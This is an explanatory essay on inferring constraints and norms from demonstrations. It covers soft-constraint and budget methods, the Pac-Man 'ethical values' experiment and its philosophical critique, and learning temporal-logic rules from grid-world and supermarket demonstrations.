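The other half of the 2021 paper is about how an agent should choose between the task and the rule. A penalty already implies a trade-off, but people don't always make trade-offs consistently. To build an agent that chooses as people do, the team used multi-alternative decision field theory (MDFT), a psychological model in which a person considers one attribute of the options at a time and gradually builds up a preference.

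In the grid, the options are the moves available from the current cell. They have two attributes: how good the move looks in the nominal world, and how good it looks in the world with learned penalties. At each step of the deliberation, the agent attends to one attribute at random, with probabilities set by the designer. Each move gains or loses preference depending on how it compares with the average of the other moves on that attribute:

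$$P(t+1)=S\,P(t)+V(t+1)$$

$P$ holds the accumulated preferences, and $V$ holds the latest gains and losses. The matrix $S$ carries over most of the earlier preference and makes similar options inhibit one another. The agent takes the move with the highest preference after a fixed number of steps, or once one move's preference passes a threshold.

The paper's argument for MDFT is the compromise effect, people's tendency to choose a middling option over two that are each good in only one respect. Suppose the nominal policy gives three moves probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the constrained policy gives them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Any weighted average of the two policies gives the middle move exactly 1/3, and at least one of the others gets that much or more. Averaging can therefore never make the middle move the sole favourite, but MDFT can.

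The team also proves that MDFT can produce any set of choice probabilities if it has as many attributes as there are moves. In the proof, each attribute favours a single move and the agent stops after looking at one attribute, so the deliberation is just a lottery with the desired odds. It is not known whether the two-attribute version can reproduce every weighted average, although it came close in simulations.

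The team compared the MDFT agent with two alternatives on 100 random grids. A greedy agent took the move with the highest value in either world. A weighted-average agent mixed the two policies' probabilities and sampled a move from the result. For each grid, the team learned penalties from 200 demonstrations, then tried eleven weightings of the task against the rule. The MDFT agent took shorter paths than the weighted-average agent, incurred lower penalties and violated fewer constraints. It also stayed closer to the paths of an optimal agent that knew the true constraints, especially when the rule had more weight.

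The demonstrators were all simulated, and the team left experiments with people to future work, so these results don't show that the agent chooses as people do. Shorter paths and fewer violations suggest better optimisation, and some of that advantage probably comes from how the agents pick their moves. When all the weight is on one world, the MDFT agent always takes the best move, while the weighted-average agent still draws at random and sometimes takes a bad one. The comparison lacked a fairer baseline that averages the two worlds and then takes the top-scoring move.

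### A budget for violations

*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) uses the other meaning of "soft", a cap on average cost. In its example, the rule limits average energy use to three units, so a single demonstration can use more without contradicting the rule.

The method takes the reward and the size of the budget as given and learns the costs. It alternates between two steps. First, the agent looks for the policy with the highest reward that stays within the budget under the current costs. Then the learner raises the costs of the policies the agent has found so far, while keeping the expert's average cost within the budget. On a grid, this assigns high costs to cells that the agent visits and the expert doesn't.

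Gaurav and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their method ends up with a policy that produces the same paths as the expert's, assuming that no other policy earns exactly the same expected reward. The proof relies on a constraint that rules out every policy that earns more than the expert's, whether or not it enters forbidden cells. The theorem therefore guarantees that the method matches the expert's behaviour, but not that it recovers the rule. The version they ran uses a simpler calculation, and the guarantee of matching behaviour no longer holds.

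They tested it on two 7-by-7 grids, averaging over five runs. They compared it with GAIL-Constraint, which adapts a method for imitating an expert, and ICRL, which learns hard constraints with a neural network. In the table, rule error is the mean squared difference between the true and learned costs, and behaviour gap measures how differently the agent and the expert distribute their visits.

| Method | Rule error, grid A | Rule error, grid B | Behaviour gap, grid A | Behaviour gap, grid B |
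|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL-Constraint | 0.31 | 0.25 | 1.76 | 1.29 |
| ICRL | 0.11 | 0.21 | 1.73 | 2.15 |
| Gaurav and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 1.26 |

On grid B, the new method's rule error was about a sixth of GAIL-Constraint's, but its behaviour was hardly any closer to the expert's, so a low score on one measure does not reliably predict a low score on the other.

The rule error and the behaviour gap diverged further when some moves were random. When 10% of moves on grid A went in a random direction, the rule error fell from 0.08 to 0.02. It was 0.03 with 30% random moves and back to 0.08 with 50%. Gaurav and colleagues explain that a little randomness takes agents to more cells, which gives the learner more to compare, while too much makes the demonstrations too noisy. The behaviour gap rose with each increase in randomness, from 0.36 to 1.29.

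The designer chooses the budget. Gaurav and colleagues argue that they can fix it without losing anything, because doubling both the costs and the budget leaves the rule unchanged. Their argument holds only if costs can be any size, but their neural network limits each one to between 0 and 1. When they raised the budget from 0.99 to 2.99 and 5.99, the learner marked more of the grid as costly and its error increased.

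The method also doesn't model the expert's mistakes separately. Gaurav and colleagues expect that if the expert behaves suboptimally, the learner will find a different constraint under which the flawed demonstrations would be optimal.

### Is a violation a price or a slip?

Suppose again that the route through a marked cell costs 2 and the detour costs 3, and that demonstrators cross the cell on 10% of trips. If they are noisily optimal agents paying a penalty $p$, the maximum-entropy model gives

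$$\frac{0.1}{0.9}=\frac{e^{-(2+p)}}{e^{-3}}$$

so $p=1+\ln 9\approx 3.2$. But the cell may instead be strictly forbidden, with demonstrators entering it by accident one time in ten. Both explanations give each trip the same 10% chance of a crossing, so they fit any set of these demonstrations equally well. A thousand more trips would give a more precise estimate of the 10% without showing what causes it.

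A budget is also consistent with occasional crossings. A perfect optimiser that is allowed to cross the cell on an average of one trip in ten will cross that often, because each crossing saves 1.

If a demonstrator slips on a slippery floor, a record of its actions shows that it chose to go somewhere else. The record can't reveal a lapse of attention, because in that case the demonstrator did choose the wrong move.

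It helps to change how much reward an agent loses by taking the detour, then observe its behavior again. The table shows how often each kind of agent would cross the cell.

| Reason for the crossings | Detour costs 1 | Detour costs 3 | Detour costs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 3.2, noisily optimal agent | 1.5% | 10% | 69% |
| Ban, with accidents on 10% of trips | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Budget of one crossing in ten trips, perfect optimiser | 0% | 10% | 10% |

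A longer detour makes it possible to tell the penalty from the ban, but telling the ban from the budget requires a task where crossing has no benefit. These figures assume that accidents are equally common whatever the stakes. If people are more careless when they hurry, a ban with accidents will look more like a price.

Even if the agent is accepting a penalty for breaking the rule, the estimate of 3.2 depends on how consistently it chooses the better route. The same 10% implies a penalty of 2.1 if the agent is twice as consistent as the model assumes, and 5.4 if it is half as consistent. Demonstrations with two detours of different lengths would let the learner estimate both the penalty and the consistency. The maps of Glazier and colleagues contain detours of various lengths, but a penalty of 50 outweighs nearly all of them.

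### Allowing for mistakes, and asking which trips were worse

A learner that expects occasional mistakes can keep a rule after seeing one violation. Suppose it assumes that demonstrators break a ban 5% of the time, and it sees one crossing in 20 trips. With the same costs of 2 and 3, those trips are nearly two billion times as likely under the ban as with no rule. They would be impossible under a ban that allowed no mistakes. The result still doesn't favour a ban over a price, because a penalty of about 3.9 also predicts crossings on 5% of trips.

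Papadimitriou and colleagues' Bayesian method allows for imperfect demonstrators and random moves. They report that it infers constraints more accurately than earlier methods and therefore produces safer policies. A hierarchical version divides a large domain into parts, infers the constraints in each part separately, then combines them.

Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, add a different kind of evidence. Their learner receives groups of demonstrations that a person has ranked from better to worse, and it treats each constraint as a penalty. The starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of preferences, in which the probability that someone prefers path $A$ to path $B$ is

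$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}$$

Papadimitriou and Brown extend it to allow wider margins for some preferences than others, reflecting how serious each violation is. According to the dissertation *Constraint Inference in Control and Reinforcement Learning*, people who rank whole groups of demonstrations don't have to compare every pair. The learner also doesn't have to calculate a new policy at every iteration, which reduces the computation needed for the search.

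Rankings can help show whether demonstrators broke the rule by accident or because they accepted the penalty, since rankings don't depend on how often violations happen. With a penalty of 3.2, a trip through the marked cell loses 5.2 in total, only 2.2 more than the detour. If a person judges the crossings to be far worse than that, the crossings were probably accidents, and the learner should set a much higher penalty than their frequency suggests. But the person doing the ranking has to recognise violations and judge how serious they are, so the learner no longer works out the rule from behaviour alone.

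## Did Pac-Man learn not to eat ghosts from demonstrations?

Unlike most of the grid learners, the Pac-Man agent of Noothigattu and colleagues had to learn both the task and the rule against eating ghosts. The published version, *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2019), reports the same numbers as the 2018 preprint.

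### The game and the demonstrations

Pac-Man earns 10 points for each of the maze's 97 dots and 500 for eating them all. He loses 1 point with each step. If a ghost catches him, he loses 500 points and the game ends. The maze also has two capsules. When Pac-Man eats one, the ghosts become "scared" for 40 frames, during which they move at half speed and he can eat them for 200 points each. An eaten ghost returns to the centre of the maze and can chase him again.

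Noothigattu and colleagues put the highest possible score at 2,170. The dots and the win are worth 1,470 points and eating four ghosts adds 800, but each step subtracts a point, and clearing the maze takes more than 100 steps. A player who eats no ghosts can score at most 1,370, more than a third below the maximum.

The researchers would have preferred human demonstrators but generated the games with a program. They trained a player on the ordinary game reward plus −1,000 for each ghost eaten, for a net loss of 800 points per ghost. To imitate human error, they had it make a random move 3% of the time, which is at least three times in an average game. They gave the learner 100 of these games. The player had been trained both to win and to avoid eating ghosts, so its games show the task and the rule together.

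### From games to weights

The reward inferred from the demonstrations could depend on only four features: the number of dots eaten, the number of ghosts eaten, whether Pac-Man won, and whether he lost. These did not include the penalty for each step.

It used an algorithm for copying an expert from Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and calculates its average total for each feature, counting later events for less. It then finds the feature weights under which the demonstrators outscore that policy by the widest margin, and computes the best policy for those weights. It repeats these steps, each time finding weights under which the demonstrators outscore every policy found so far, and stops when the margin is negligible.

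The algorithm outputs a list of policies, each with its own weights, and the designer can pick one by inspection. Abbeel and Ng prove that at least one of them does nearly as well as the demonstrators on the demonstrators' own unknown reward, provided that reward is a weighted sum of the features. They guarantee nothing about the weights. In one of their tests, a person drove a simulated car, favoring the right lane over the middle and the middle over the left. The learned policy drove in much the same way, but its weights for the middle and left lanes were almost identical, at 0.0078 and 0.0077.

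For Pac-Man, the learned weights (in thousandths) were 2.84 for eating a dot, 55.07 for a win, −970.59 for eating a ghost and −234.34 for a loss. Noothigattu and colleagues say the ghost weight clearly shows that the learner had found the rule against eating ghosts. They then used ordinary reinforcement learning to train a "constraint policy" on the learned reward.

### Two policies and a switch

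They trained a second policy, the "reward policy", on the game's points. It used Q-learning, which estimates by trial and error how much future reward each action will bring. Pac-Man has too many states to list in a table, so each estimate was a weighted sum of features such as the distance to the nearest dot or the nearest scared ghost.

Noothigattu and colleagues give several reasons for keeping both policies, though using only the constraint policy may seem safer. People who are good at showing what not to do may be poor at scoring points, and an agent that learns from them would pick up their mistakes. Demonstrations may also be missing for parts of a domain that are dangerous or too dull to record. An agent with both policies might combine them in ways that no demonstrator thought of, and an observer can see at every moment which policy the agent is using.

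A contextual bandit chose between the two policies at every step of the game. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward for that option. In the contextual version, the player first sees some facts about the situation and learns which option gives the highest reward in which circumstances. Here, the only fact that varied was Pac-Man's distance from the nearest scared ghost.

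The bandit used Thompson sampling. It keeps a probability distribution over how well each policy pays in a given context, draws one guess for each policy from that distribution, and plays the policy with the higher guess. It then updates the distribution with the payoff it received, which was

$$\lambda\left(r^{C}+\gamma V^{C}\right)+(1-\lambda)\left(r^{R}+\gamma V^{R}\right)$$

Here $r^{C}$ is the step's reward under the learned weights and $r^{R}$ is its reward in the game. $V^{C}$ and $V^{R}$ are the expected future rewards from the next state under the constraint policy and the reward policy, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The designer sets the trade-off weight $\lambda$. The bandit should always play the reward policy when $\lambda$ is 0 and the constraint policy when $\lambda$ is 1.

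A designer could combine a task and a rule more simply by adding the two rewards and training one policy on the sum, or by pooling demonstrations of both kinds and learning from the mixture. Noothigattu and colleagues describe both alternatives but chose to switch between policies because it makes the agent's choices easier to follow. They did not test the alternatives, so the experiment can't show whether the agent played better with two policies than it would have with one.

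### The scores

Pac-Man learned from demonstrations not to eat ghosts, at least in this maze. In 100 games, the constraint policy ate three ghosts and averaged 1,268.52 points. The reward policy averaged 1,675.86 points over 100 games, with a best game of 2,144.

The constraint policy also played the game very well. It averaged 93% of the 1,370 points available without eating ghosts, while the reward policy averaged 77% of its own maximum. A loss scores at least 1,000 points less than a perfect ghost-free win, so the constraint policy must have won at least 90 of its 100 games. Learning only "don't eat ghosts" would not have led it to clear the maze.

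This weakens the case for the second policy in this experiment. Combining the two policies could gain at most about 100 points per game without breaking the rule. The benefit might be larger with human demonstrators who follow the rule but play badly, which is the situation Noothigattu and colleagues had in mind.

They then trained the bandit with different values of $\lambda$, using 100 training games and 100 test games for each. Pac-Man ate many ghosts when $\lambda$ was 0.215 or lower, and almost none when it was above 0.22.

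A rough calculation shows why the change was so abrupt. Before training the constraint policy, the team rescaled the learned weights to about the same total size as the game's weights, which makes the ghost weight about −930. Based on immediate reward alone, a ghost is worth $200(1-\lambda)-930\lambda$ to the bandit, which falls to zero when $\lambda$ is about 0.18. Every ghost has the same value, so if one is worth eating, nearly all of them are. The actual switch came slightly later, presumably because a ghost's value also includes expected future rewards.

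The same calculation shows that the combined system would break the rule for a large enough reward. One of the agents that Noothigattu and colleagues filmed had a $\lambda$ of 0.4. If the game awarded more than about 620 points per ghost and the team retrained the system with the same $\lambda$, eating ghosts would become worthwhile again.

For moderate values of $\lambda$ above the tipping point, the bandit used the constraint policy whenever a ghost was edible and the reward policy at all other times. This makes sense, because Pac-Man can only break the rule while a ghost is edible. But the bandit had little else to learn, since its only information about the game was the distance to the nearest edible ghost. The designers say they kept the context this small to demonstrate the switching.

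### What the weights contain

The algorithm requires the vector of learned weights to have length 1, so only the ratios between weights can be compared. The table divides each set of weights by its weight for a dot.

| Reward | Dot | Win | Ghost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 1 | 50 | 20 | −50 |
| Learned from ordinary play | 1 | 57 | 116 | −389 |
| Used to train the demonstrator | 1 | 50 | −80 | −50 |
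| Learned from the demonstrations | 1 | 19 | −342 | −83 |

The second row is a sanity check that Noothigattu and colleagues ran before turning to the rule. They gave the learner 100 games from the reward policy, which had no reason to avoid eating ghosts, and report that it recovered a reward very similar to the original. The learned weights all have the right signs, and they say these weights lead to almost the same optimal play, but the ratios are far off. Eating a ghost is worth two wins under the learned weights, when it should be worth less than half of one. The penalty for losing is nearly seven times the reward for winning, when the two should be equal in size.

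The errors hardly matter in the ordinary game, because Pac-Man can eat the ghosts and still win. They would matter if the rules changed so that eating a ghost ended the game without a win. Under the true reward, Pac-Man should then always try to win, because a win is worth 500 points and a ghost is worth 200. Under the learned weights, he should eat a ghost whenever fewer than 59 dots remain (leaving aside discounting and the risk of being caught).

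The weights learned from the ghost-avoiding games are distorted too. Eating a ghost should be 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, but the learned weights made it almost 18 times as bad. If the −1,000 penalty replaced the game's +200 reward instead of being added to it, the true ratio would be 2, which is still far below 18.

Suppose Pac-Man would win if he ate a ghost and lose if he didn't. Under the demonstrator's reward, eating the ghost scores higher, because −800 for the ghost plus 500 for the win is −300, compared with −500 for losing. Under the learned reward, losing scores much higher. The demonstrations would rarely have contained such a choice, since a scared ghost can't kill Pac-Man, so the learner had little evidence of what the demonstrator would do.

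The intended rule was simply not to eat ghosts, and the −1,000 was only used to produce a player that avoided them. The learned reward is arguably closer to that rule, but the size of its ghost weight is poor evidence of how strict the rule is, because the learner also exaggerated the weight in the sanity check, where eating ghosts was allowed.

The algorithm can produce this kind of distortion. In each round, it sets the weights in the direction of the remaining difference between the demonstrators' averages and those of the policies found so far. A large ghost weight can therefore mean that the earlier policies ate too many ghosts, whether the demonstrators' penalty for eating one was moderate or enormous.

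### Can the rule be subtracted out?

The "constraint" reward also includes the task. It has positive weights for eating dots and winning and a negative weight for losing, all unrelated to the rule against eating ghosts. Under these weights, eating all the dots and winning adds 331 to the reward, about a third the size of the penalty for eating one ghost.

Glazier and colleagues define a soft constraint as a penalty subtracted from the game's reward. If the learned reward has this form, subtracting the learned weights from the game's weights should leave the penalty that represents the rule. The two sets of weights first need a common scale, and the table shows the penalty that remains after three ways of choosing one. The last, used by Noothigattu and colleagues, scales the four learned weights so that their absolute values add up to about the same total as the game's.

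| Scale | Dot penalty | Win penalty | Ghost penalty | Loss penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True penalty | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Match the dot weights | 0 | 306 | 3,618 | 325 |
| Match the win weights | −16 | 0 | 9,012 | 1,628 |
| Match the total size | 7 | 447 | 1,130 | −275 |

Every version puts the largest penalty on eating ghosts, so the learner identified the forbidden act. The last version gets the size of that penalty nearly right, but it also subtracts 447 points for winning and adds 275 for losing. No version isolates the rule. A designer could keep the ghost weight and delete the other three, but only if they already knew which weight represents the rule.

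The designers had also made the rule easy to find. One of the four features was the number of ghosts eaten, so the learner only had to give that feature a negative weight rather than discover that eating a ghost was the forbidden act.

With a different set of features, the learner could have inferred other rules from the same games. Pac-Man would also eat no ghosts if he had to avoid capsules, or anything scared. Knowing whether the demonstrator ate capsules would help separate these rules, but the four features don't record capsules or distances. Other experiments have since withheld the feature that directly records the violation, which is a harder test.

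Pac-Man's behaviour matched the demonstrations well. The experiment supports rule recovery only in the limited sense that the learner correctly penalised eating ghosts, an act the designers had already named. It doesn't test transfer to other mazes, since Noothigattu and colleagues trained and tested Pac-Man in the same one.

### Is avoiding ghosts ethical behaviour?

The title of the 2019 paper refers to teaching agents "ethical values". Rossi and Mattei (2018), who both worked on the Pac-Man experiment, use similar language in *Building Ethically Bounded AI* about an earlier system that recommended films. A parent could give that system examples of what a child may and may not watch. Rossi and Mattei describe it as learning two policies, "a reward-based one and an ethical one", and present the Pac-Man experiment as an extension of it.

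Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) argue in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that there is no principled basis for calling Pac-Man's behaviour moral. Metanormative theory is the branch of philosophy that studies what moral, prudential and other standards have in common. Knoks and Slavkovik note that the Pac-Man team never quite calls the constraint policy ethical, but they think the team implies it.

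Knoks and Slavkovik start from the meaning of "moral". To call an action moral is to judge it morally right, good or fitting, and each of these judgements needs a standard. In a reinforcement learner, a reward function can provide one. If the reward represents the agent's own interests, the best policy is the one that serves those interests best. Morality can conflict with self-interest, so it needs its own reward function. The game's points provide a standard for playing well, but the reward behind the constraint policy mixes those points with the intended moral penalty. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that this mixed reward represents neither morality nor self-interest, and so can't be used to judge an action as moral.

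The weights support this criticism. If the learned reward were a moral standard, eating a dot would be a small good deed, and being caught by a ghost would be about a quarter as wrong as eating one. (Knoks and Slavkovik misprint the weight for winning as 0.5507, ten times its real value. This makes the task look more prominent than it is, but their point holds with the correct figure.)

The best reply is that the standard can be outside the agent. Noothigattu and colleagues chose a rule, then counted how often Pac-Man broke it. The count doesn't depend on which reward produced the behaviour. Knoks and Slavkovik themselves describe how researchers in normative multi-agent systems stipulate that certain norms are moral and call behaviour moral if it complies with them. They accept that this gives clear criteria, but doubt that it reflects how metanormative theory understands morality.

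The demonstrator was only maximising a reward, but Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz argue in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* that a method for inferring norms can work even when the observed agent acts strictly on a reward function.

This reply supports the claim that Pac-Man complied with a rule his designers had chosen, but not that he learned an ethical value, because nothing in the learned reward distinguishes a violation from an ordinary bad result. The experiment used a separate term for the rule, −1,000, to train the demonstrator, but the learner didn't recover that term separately.

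Knoks and Slavkovik prefer an approach by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which gives each value its own reward function and ranks the functions by importance. Such an agent would meet their objection about mixing, but a separate function can still contain a terrible standard. They also discuss a toy problem called "Cake or Death", in which an agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake people a cake or to kill them. They say its distinct ethical reward makes moral terms applicable, even though killing three people is the best action in one of its states. Rossi and Mattei leave open who should decide whether a rule is a good one.

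Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz raised an older objection about how much behaviour can reveal. In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, they criticised inverse reinforcement learning as a route to ethical machines partly because ethical judgement involves counterfactuals, meaning what an agent would have done in other circumstances. One such counterfactual is whether Pac-Man would eat a ghost to avoid losing the game. The demonstrator's reward and the learned reward lead to opposite choices in that situation, although both produce players that almost never eat a ghost in ordinary games.

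Different norms can also produce the same behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) replaced the plain ban on eating ghosts, by then called "vegan" Pac-Man, with a more complex set of written norms meant to capture benevolence. Pac-Man behaved the same way under both, so an observer watching only his games could not tell which norms he was following.

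## Can the rule be recovered as a sentence instead of a set of cells?

A robot that has crossed water may have to dry off before it uses a charger. The charger's cell is allowed when the robot is dry and forbidden when it is wet, so a list of forbidden cells can't express the rule. Nor can a list express a duty, such as visiting a charger at least once. Several researchers have therefore tried to recover rules as sentences in a formal language. This could also help with Pac-Man, where the learned weights mixed the rule with the task, because a designer can add or delete a separate sentence without changing anything else.

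### Rules about time

Linear temporal logic (LTL) starts from propositions such as "the robot is on a charger", which are true or false at each step. It joins them with "not" (¬), "if … then" (→) and other ordinary connectives, and adds operators for time. G means "always", F means "eventually", and X means "at the next step". "A U B", read "A until B", means that B is true at some step and A is true at every step before it.

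| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Never touch lava | G ¬lava |
| Reach a charger at some point | F charger |
| After touching water, dry off before recharging | G (water → (¬charger U drying tile)) |

The last formula also requires a wet robot to dry off eventually, even if it never recharges, because "until" requires the robot to reach a drying tile at some point. The English sentence may not imply this. A formula about the past avoids the problem by requiring that, whenever the robot is on a charger, it has not touched water since it last dried off.

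To check such a formula, a computer turns it into an automaton, a small machine whose state changes as events happen. For the drying rule, the automaton only has to track whether the robot is wet and whether it has ever recharged while wet. Combining the automaton's state with the robot's position gives an ordinary Markov decision process again.

### Is a learned reward a norm?

Arnold and colleagues argue that a reward learned by IRL is not a norm, partly because nobody can use it to hold an agent to account. People expect a robot that works among them to explain its behaviour and accept correction. If someone asks a robot why it is standing in line, it might give its purpose (to get a ticket) or the norm (this is how a line works). A robot that only copies behaviour through an inferred reward has no separate rule that it could state, a bystander could dispute, or its owner could change.

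Arnold and colleagues also describe a shop where a trinket costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the agent, and where getting caught stealing costs 100. Stealing pays better than buying if the chance of getting caught is below 30%, and an IRL learner trained on the behavior of such a thief will learn to steal. A formula learned from thieves would be just as bad. They accept that this problem affects any learning from observation, but they think the mistake is harder to correct in a reward than in a formula.

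This argument is weaker in very small worlds. The reward learned in Pac-Man had four named weights, so anyone could see that the weight for eating ghosts was negative and change it. The relevant part of a reward stored in a large neural network would be hard to find.

Their other argument, about memory, uses a three-state world that amounts to a patrol along three rooms in a row. A robot that enters the middle room from one end must continue to the other end. If the state records only the current room, then for any reward based on the current state, action and next state, some best policy always makes the same move from the middle room. The patrol requires moving left at some times and right at others, so no such reward can make it the only best behaviour.

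A robot without memory breaks the norms at least half the time. It achieves that minimum by tossing a coin in the middle room. If it always turns the same way, it ends up shuttling between two rooms and soon breaks a norm on every visit to the middle one. Arnold and colleagues' claim that every policy without memory breaks the norms half the time therefore holds only for the best case.

Kasenberg and colleagues tried to show the same problem with a simulated care robot. At each step, the patient had a 10% chance of signalling consent to care and a 10% chance of withdrawing it. The robot had to give care only if the patient's latest signal was consent. An IRL learner saw 30 demonstrations of 30 steps each. In each of 500 trials, the policy it learned took the wrong action on 30% to 70% of steps.

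Kasenberg and colleagues blame missing memory, because the state includes the current signal but not the last one. However, the state also includes whether the robot gave care on the previous step, so a robot can follow the norm perfectly by obeying each new signal and otherwise repeating its last action.

A better explanation is that the learner used one reward value for each of the six states. The robot's action determines only whether the next state records that it gave care, and its effect is the same from every state. The best action is therefore the same in every state, so the learner could only learn to always give care or never give it, and each is wrong about half the time. A reward that also depended on the action could have produced the right behaviour. The patrol is better evidence for the argument about memory.

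Kasenberg and colleagues argue that a designer who knows which missing history to add to the state practically knows the norm already. Storing the whole history doesn't work either, because the agent would never be in the same state twice and couldn't generalise. The learner could instead work out what to remember, and Kasenberg and colleagues point out that learning a formula does this through the formula's automaton.

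Arnold and colleagues argue that the formulas for norms can also be learned from behaviour, so people don't necessarily have to write them. They suggest grammatical inference, a family of methods for reconstructing an automaton from examples of the sequences it accepts or rejects.

### Scoring a sentence against chance

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, recovered the drying rule from a grid. Their learner compares two numbers for each candidate formula: the share $a$ of demonstrations that satisfy it, and the probability $c$ that an agent moving at random would satisfy it. With $N$ demonstrations, the score is

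$$N\left[a\ln\frac{a}{c}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-c}\right]$$

provided that the demonstrators do at least as well as chance. The expression in brackets is the KL divergence between the two success rates. Raising $e$ to the power of the score gives the formula's relative probability, if all the candidates were equally plausible at the start.

A formula that every path satisfies scores zero, because an agent would satisfy it whatever it did. Suppose five demonstrations all satisfy a formula. If random movement would satisfy it 90% of the time, the formula is only 1.7 times as probable as the empty one. If random movement would satisfy it 10% of the time, it is 100,000 times as probable. In the 10% case, the formula is still about 900 times as probable when one of the five demonstrations breaks it, whereas Scobee and Sastry's learner would rule it out after that one violation.

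The grid had red lava, blue water, brown drying tiles and yellow chargers. The robot already had rules to reach a charger and avoid lava. A teacher gave it five demonstrations to convey an additional rule about drying off. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues wrote a small grammar that generated 930 candidate rules, including odd ones such as requiring the robot to be wet before it enters lava.

The researchers worked out beforehand which of the 930 formulas imply which others, so they did not have to score them all. If two formulas fit the same demonstrations and one is stricter, the stricter one always scores at least as well, so the learner can skip the looser one. The learner needed to calculate the chance of random success for only 172 formulas, and the search took about 95 seconds.

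The winning formula was "if the robot is on a charger and has ever touched water, it has not touched water since it last visited a drying tile". This is exactly the intended rule, so the experiment did recover it as a sentence. But the experiment covered only one rule on one grid, and the designers supplied the colours, the grammar and the rest of the task.

The result depended heavily on the grammar. Like Scobee and Sastry's likelihood, the score always favours strictness, so the best possible formula would allow only the five demonstrated paths. The learner succeeded because the grammar couldn't express a list of five paths, and because no stricter formula among the 930 scored higher than the true one.

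Comparing with random movement is also a weaker test than Scobee and Sastry's comparison with an agent pursuing the task. If the quickest route to a charger happens to miss every brown tile, "never touch brown" gets credit because random movement would rarely satisfy it, even though an agent heading for the charger would satisfy it anyway.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues argue that a formula transfers better than a reward. They used maximum-entropy IRL to learn a reward for recharging and avoiding lava, and the agent behaved well on the original map. When they removed one charger, the best route under the same reward went through the lava. An agent that maximises its chance of satisfying a ban such as "never touch lava" would avoid the lava if there was a safe route, provided that red still meant lava on the new map.

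Later work made the search more practical. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, adapted the method to maximum causal entropy, the model that McPherson and colleagues later used for slippery floors. The running time of a straightforward version would grow exponentially with episode length, but theirs grows polynomially. Vazquez-Chanlatte et al. (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, replaced the fixed list of formulas with a search through automata, which covers far more rules than anyone could list. The learner still had to build these rules from a few propositions that the designers had defined.

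### When a simpler sentence fits just as well

In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) evolve LTL formulas by mutating and recombining them, rather than limiting the learner to a short list. Their program looks for formulas that are both short and good at distinguishing the demonstrations from random behaviour.

"Violation cost" measures how poorly a formula fits a record. It is the smallest number of steps that must be deleted from the record to make the formula true, with later steps counting less. Under "always stay on the path", an agent that strays for one step therefore has a much lower cost than one that is never on the path, whereas a true-or-false test would treat them the same.

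In the simplest test world, an agent could either try to reach a good state, which worked only 1% of the time, or not try. The true formula was "always good", and three ten-step demonstrations showed an agent that kept trying and nearly always failed. When the learner scored formulas using only the states the agent reached, it listed the true formula in 2 of 20 runs. In the other 18, it chose "always false", which is impossible to satisfy but got the same score. When it used the agent's choice of actions instead, it listed the true formula in all 20 runs.

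The result shows why a learner should consider what an agent was trying to do, but it is weak evidence that the method can find unknown rules. The world had only one proposition, "good", and the search covered only formulas that begin with "always". That leaves three formulas of the shortest possible length: "always good", "always true" and "always false". In some runs, the learner also listed longer formulas that fitted better, and Kasenberg and Scheutz leave the choice between simplicity and fit to the designer.

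The other world had a cleaning robot with a limited battery. The true formula was "always keep vacuuming until the room is clean". The three demonstrations were identical because nothing in this world was random. In all 20 runs, the learner found "the room is always clean" and "the room is always eventually clean" but never returned the true formula. The search generated the true formula but rejected it because a shorter one fitted better.

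Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that the shorter formulas may describe the behaviour better, since they produce the same paths. That's reasonable for this robot in this room, but the true formula requires a particular method of cleaning and the recovered ones require only a result, so the learner kept the task and dropped the norm. If the robot later got a mop, the recovered formulas would allow it to use the mop, but the true one would not.

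The designers again supplied the propositions, including one for each action. The search was also slow. When the learner evaluated actions, it averaged about nine hours for the cleaning world, which had only 77 states. Kasenberg and colleagues never ran the formula learner on their consent rule, so their comparison with IRL has no result for the method they favour. They say the learner could find the rule in principle but would take a long time.

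Kasenberg and colleagues tested the learner on agents that had no norms. On a 4-by-4 grid, they gave each cell a random reward, recorded an agent that maximised its reward, and used the learner to infer a formula from its behaviour. Agents that followed the inferred formulas often earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrators. They compare this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting something's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires, whether or not it has them.

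This result is useful for prediction but raises a problem for separating norms from task rewards. The learner produced norms for agents that were only pursuing rewards, so finding a sentence that fits an agent's behaviour is not evidence that the agent follows a rule.

### Duties in a supermarket

Scheutz and Little use a much simpler method to learn obligations in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning* ("deontic" means concerned with duties and permissions). If demonstrators always take the same action in a state, the learner marks that action as obligatory. If they take different actions, it marks each of those actions as permitted. It treats every other action as forbidden, which is the overcaution that Kim and colleagues warn about.

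Scheutz and Little trained a shopper to reach the baskets quickly in a simulated supermarket, a grid of 19 by 23 cells. They penalized it for breaking the store's norms and recorded 1,000 of its trips. The learner used these trips to identify an obligatory action in 278 of the 349 cells where the shopper had a decision to make. A new agent restricted to the obligatory and permitted actions completed the task almost every time from the start of training, while an unrestricted agent needed about 1,500 episodes to do well.

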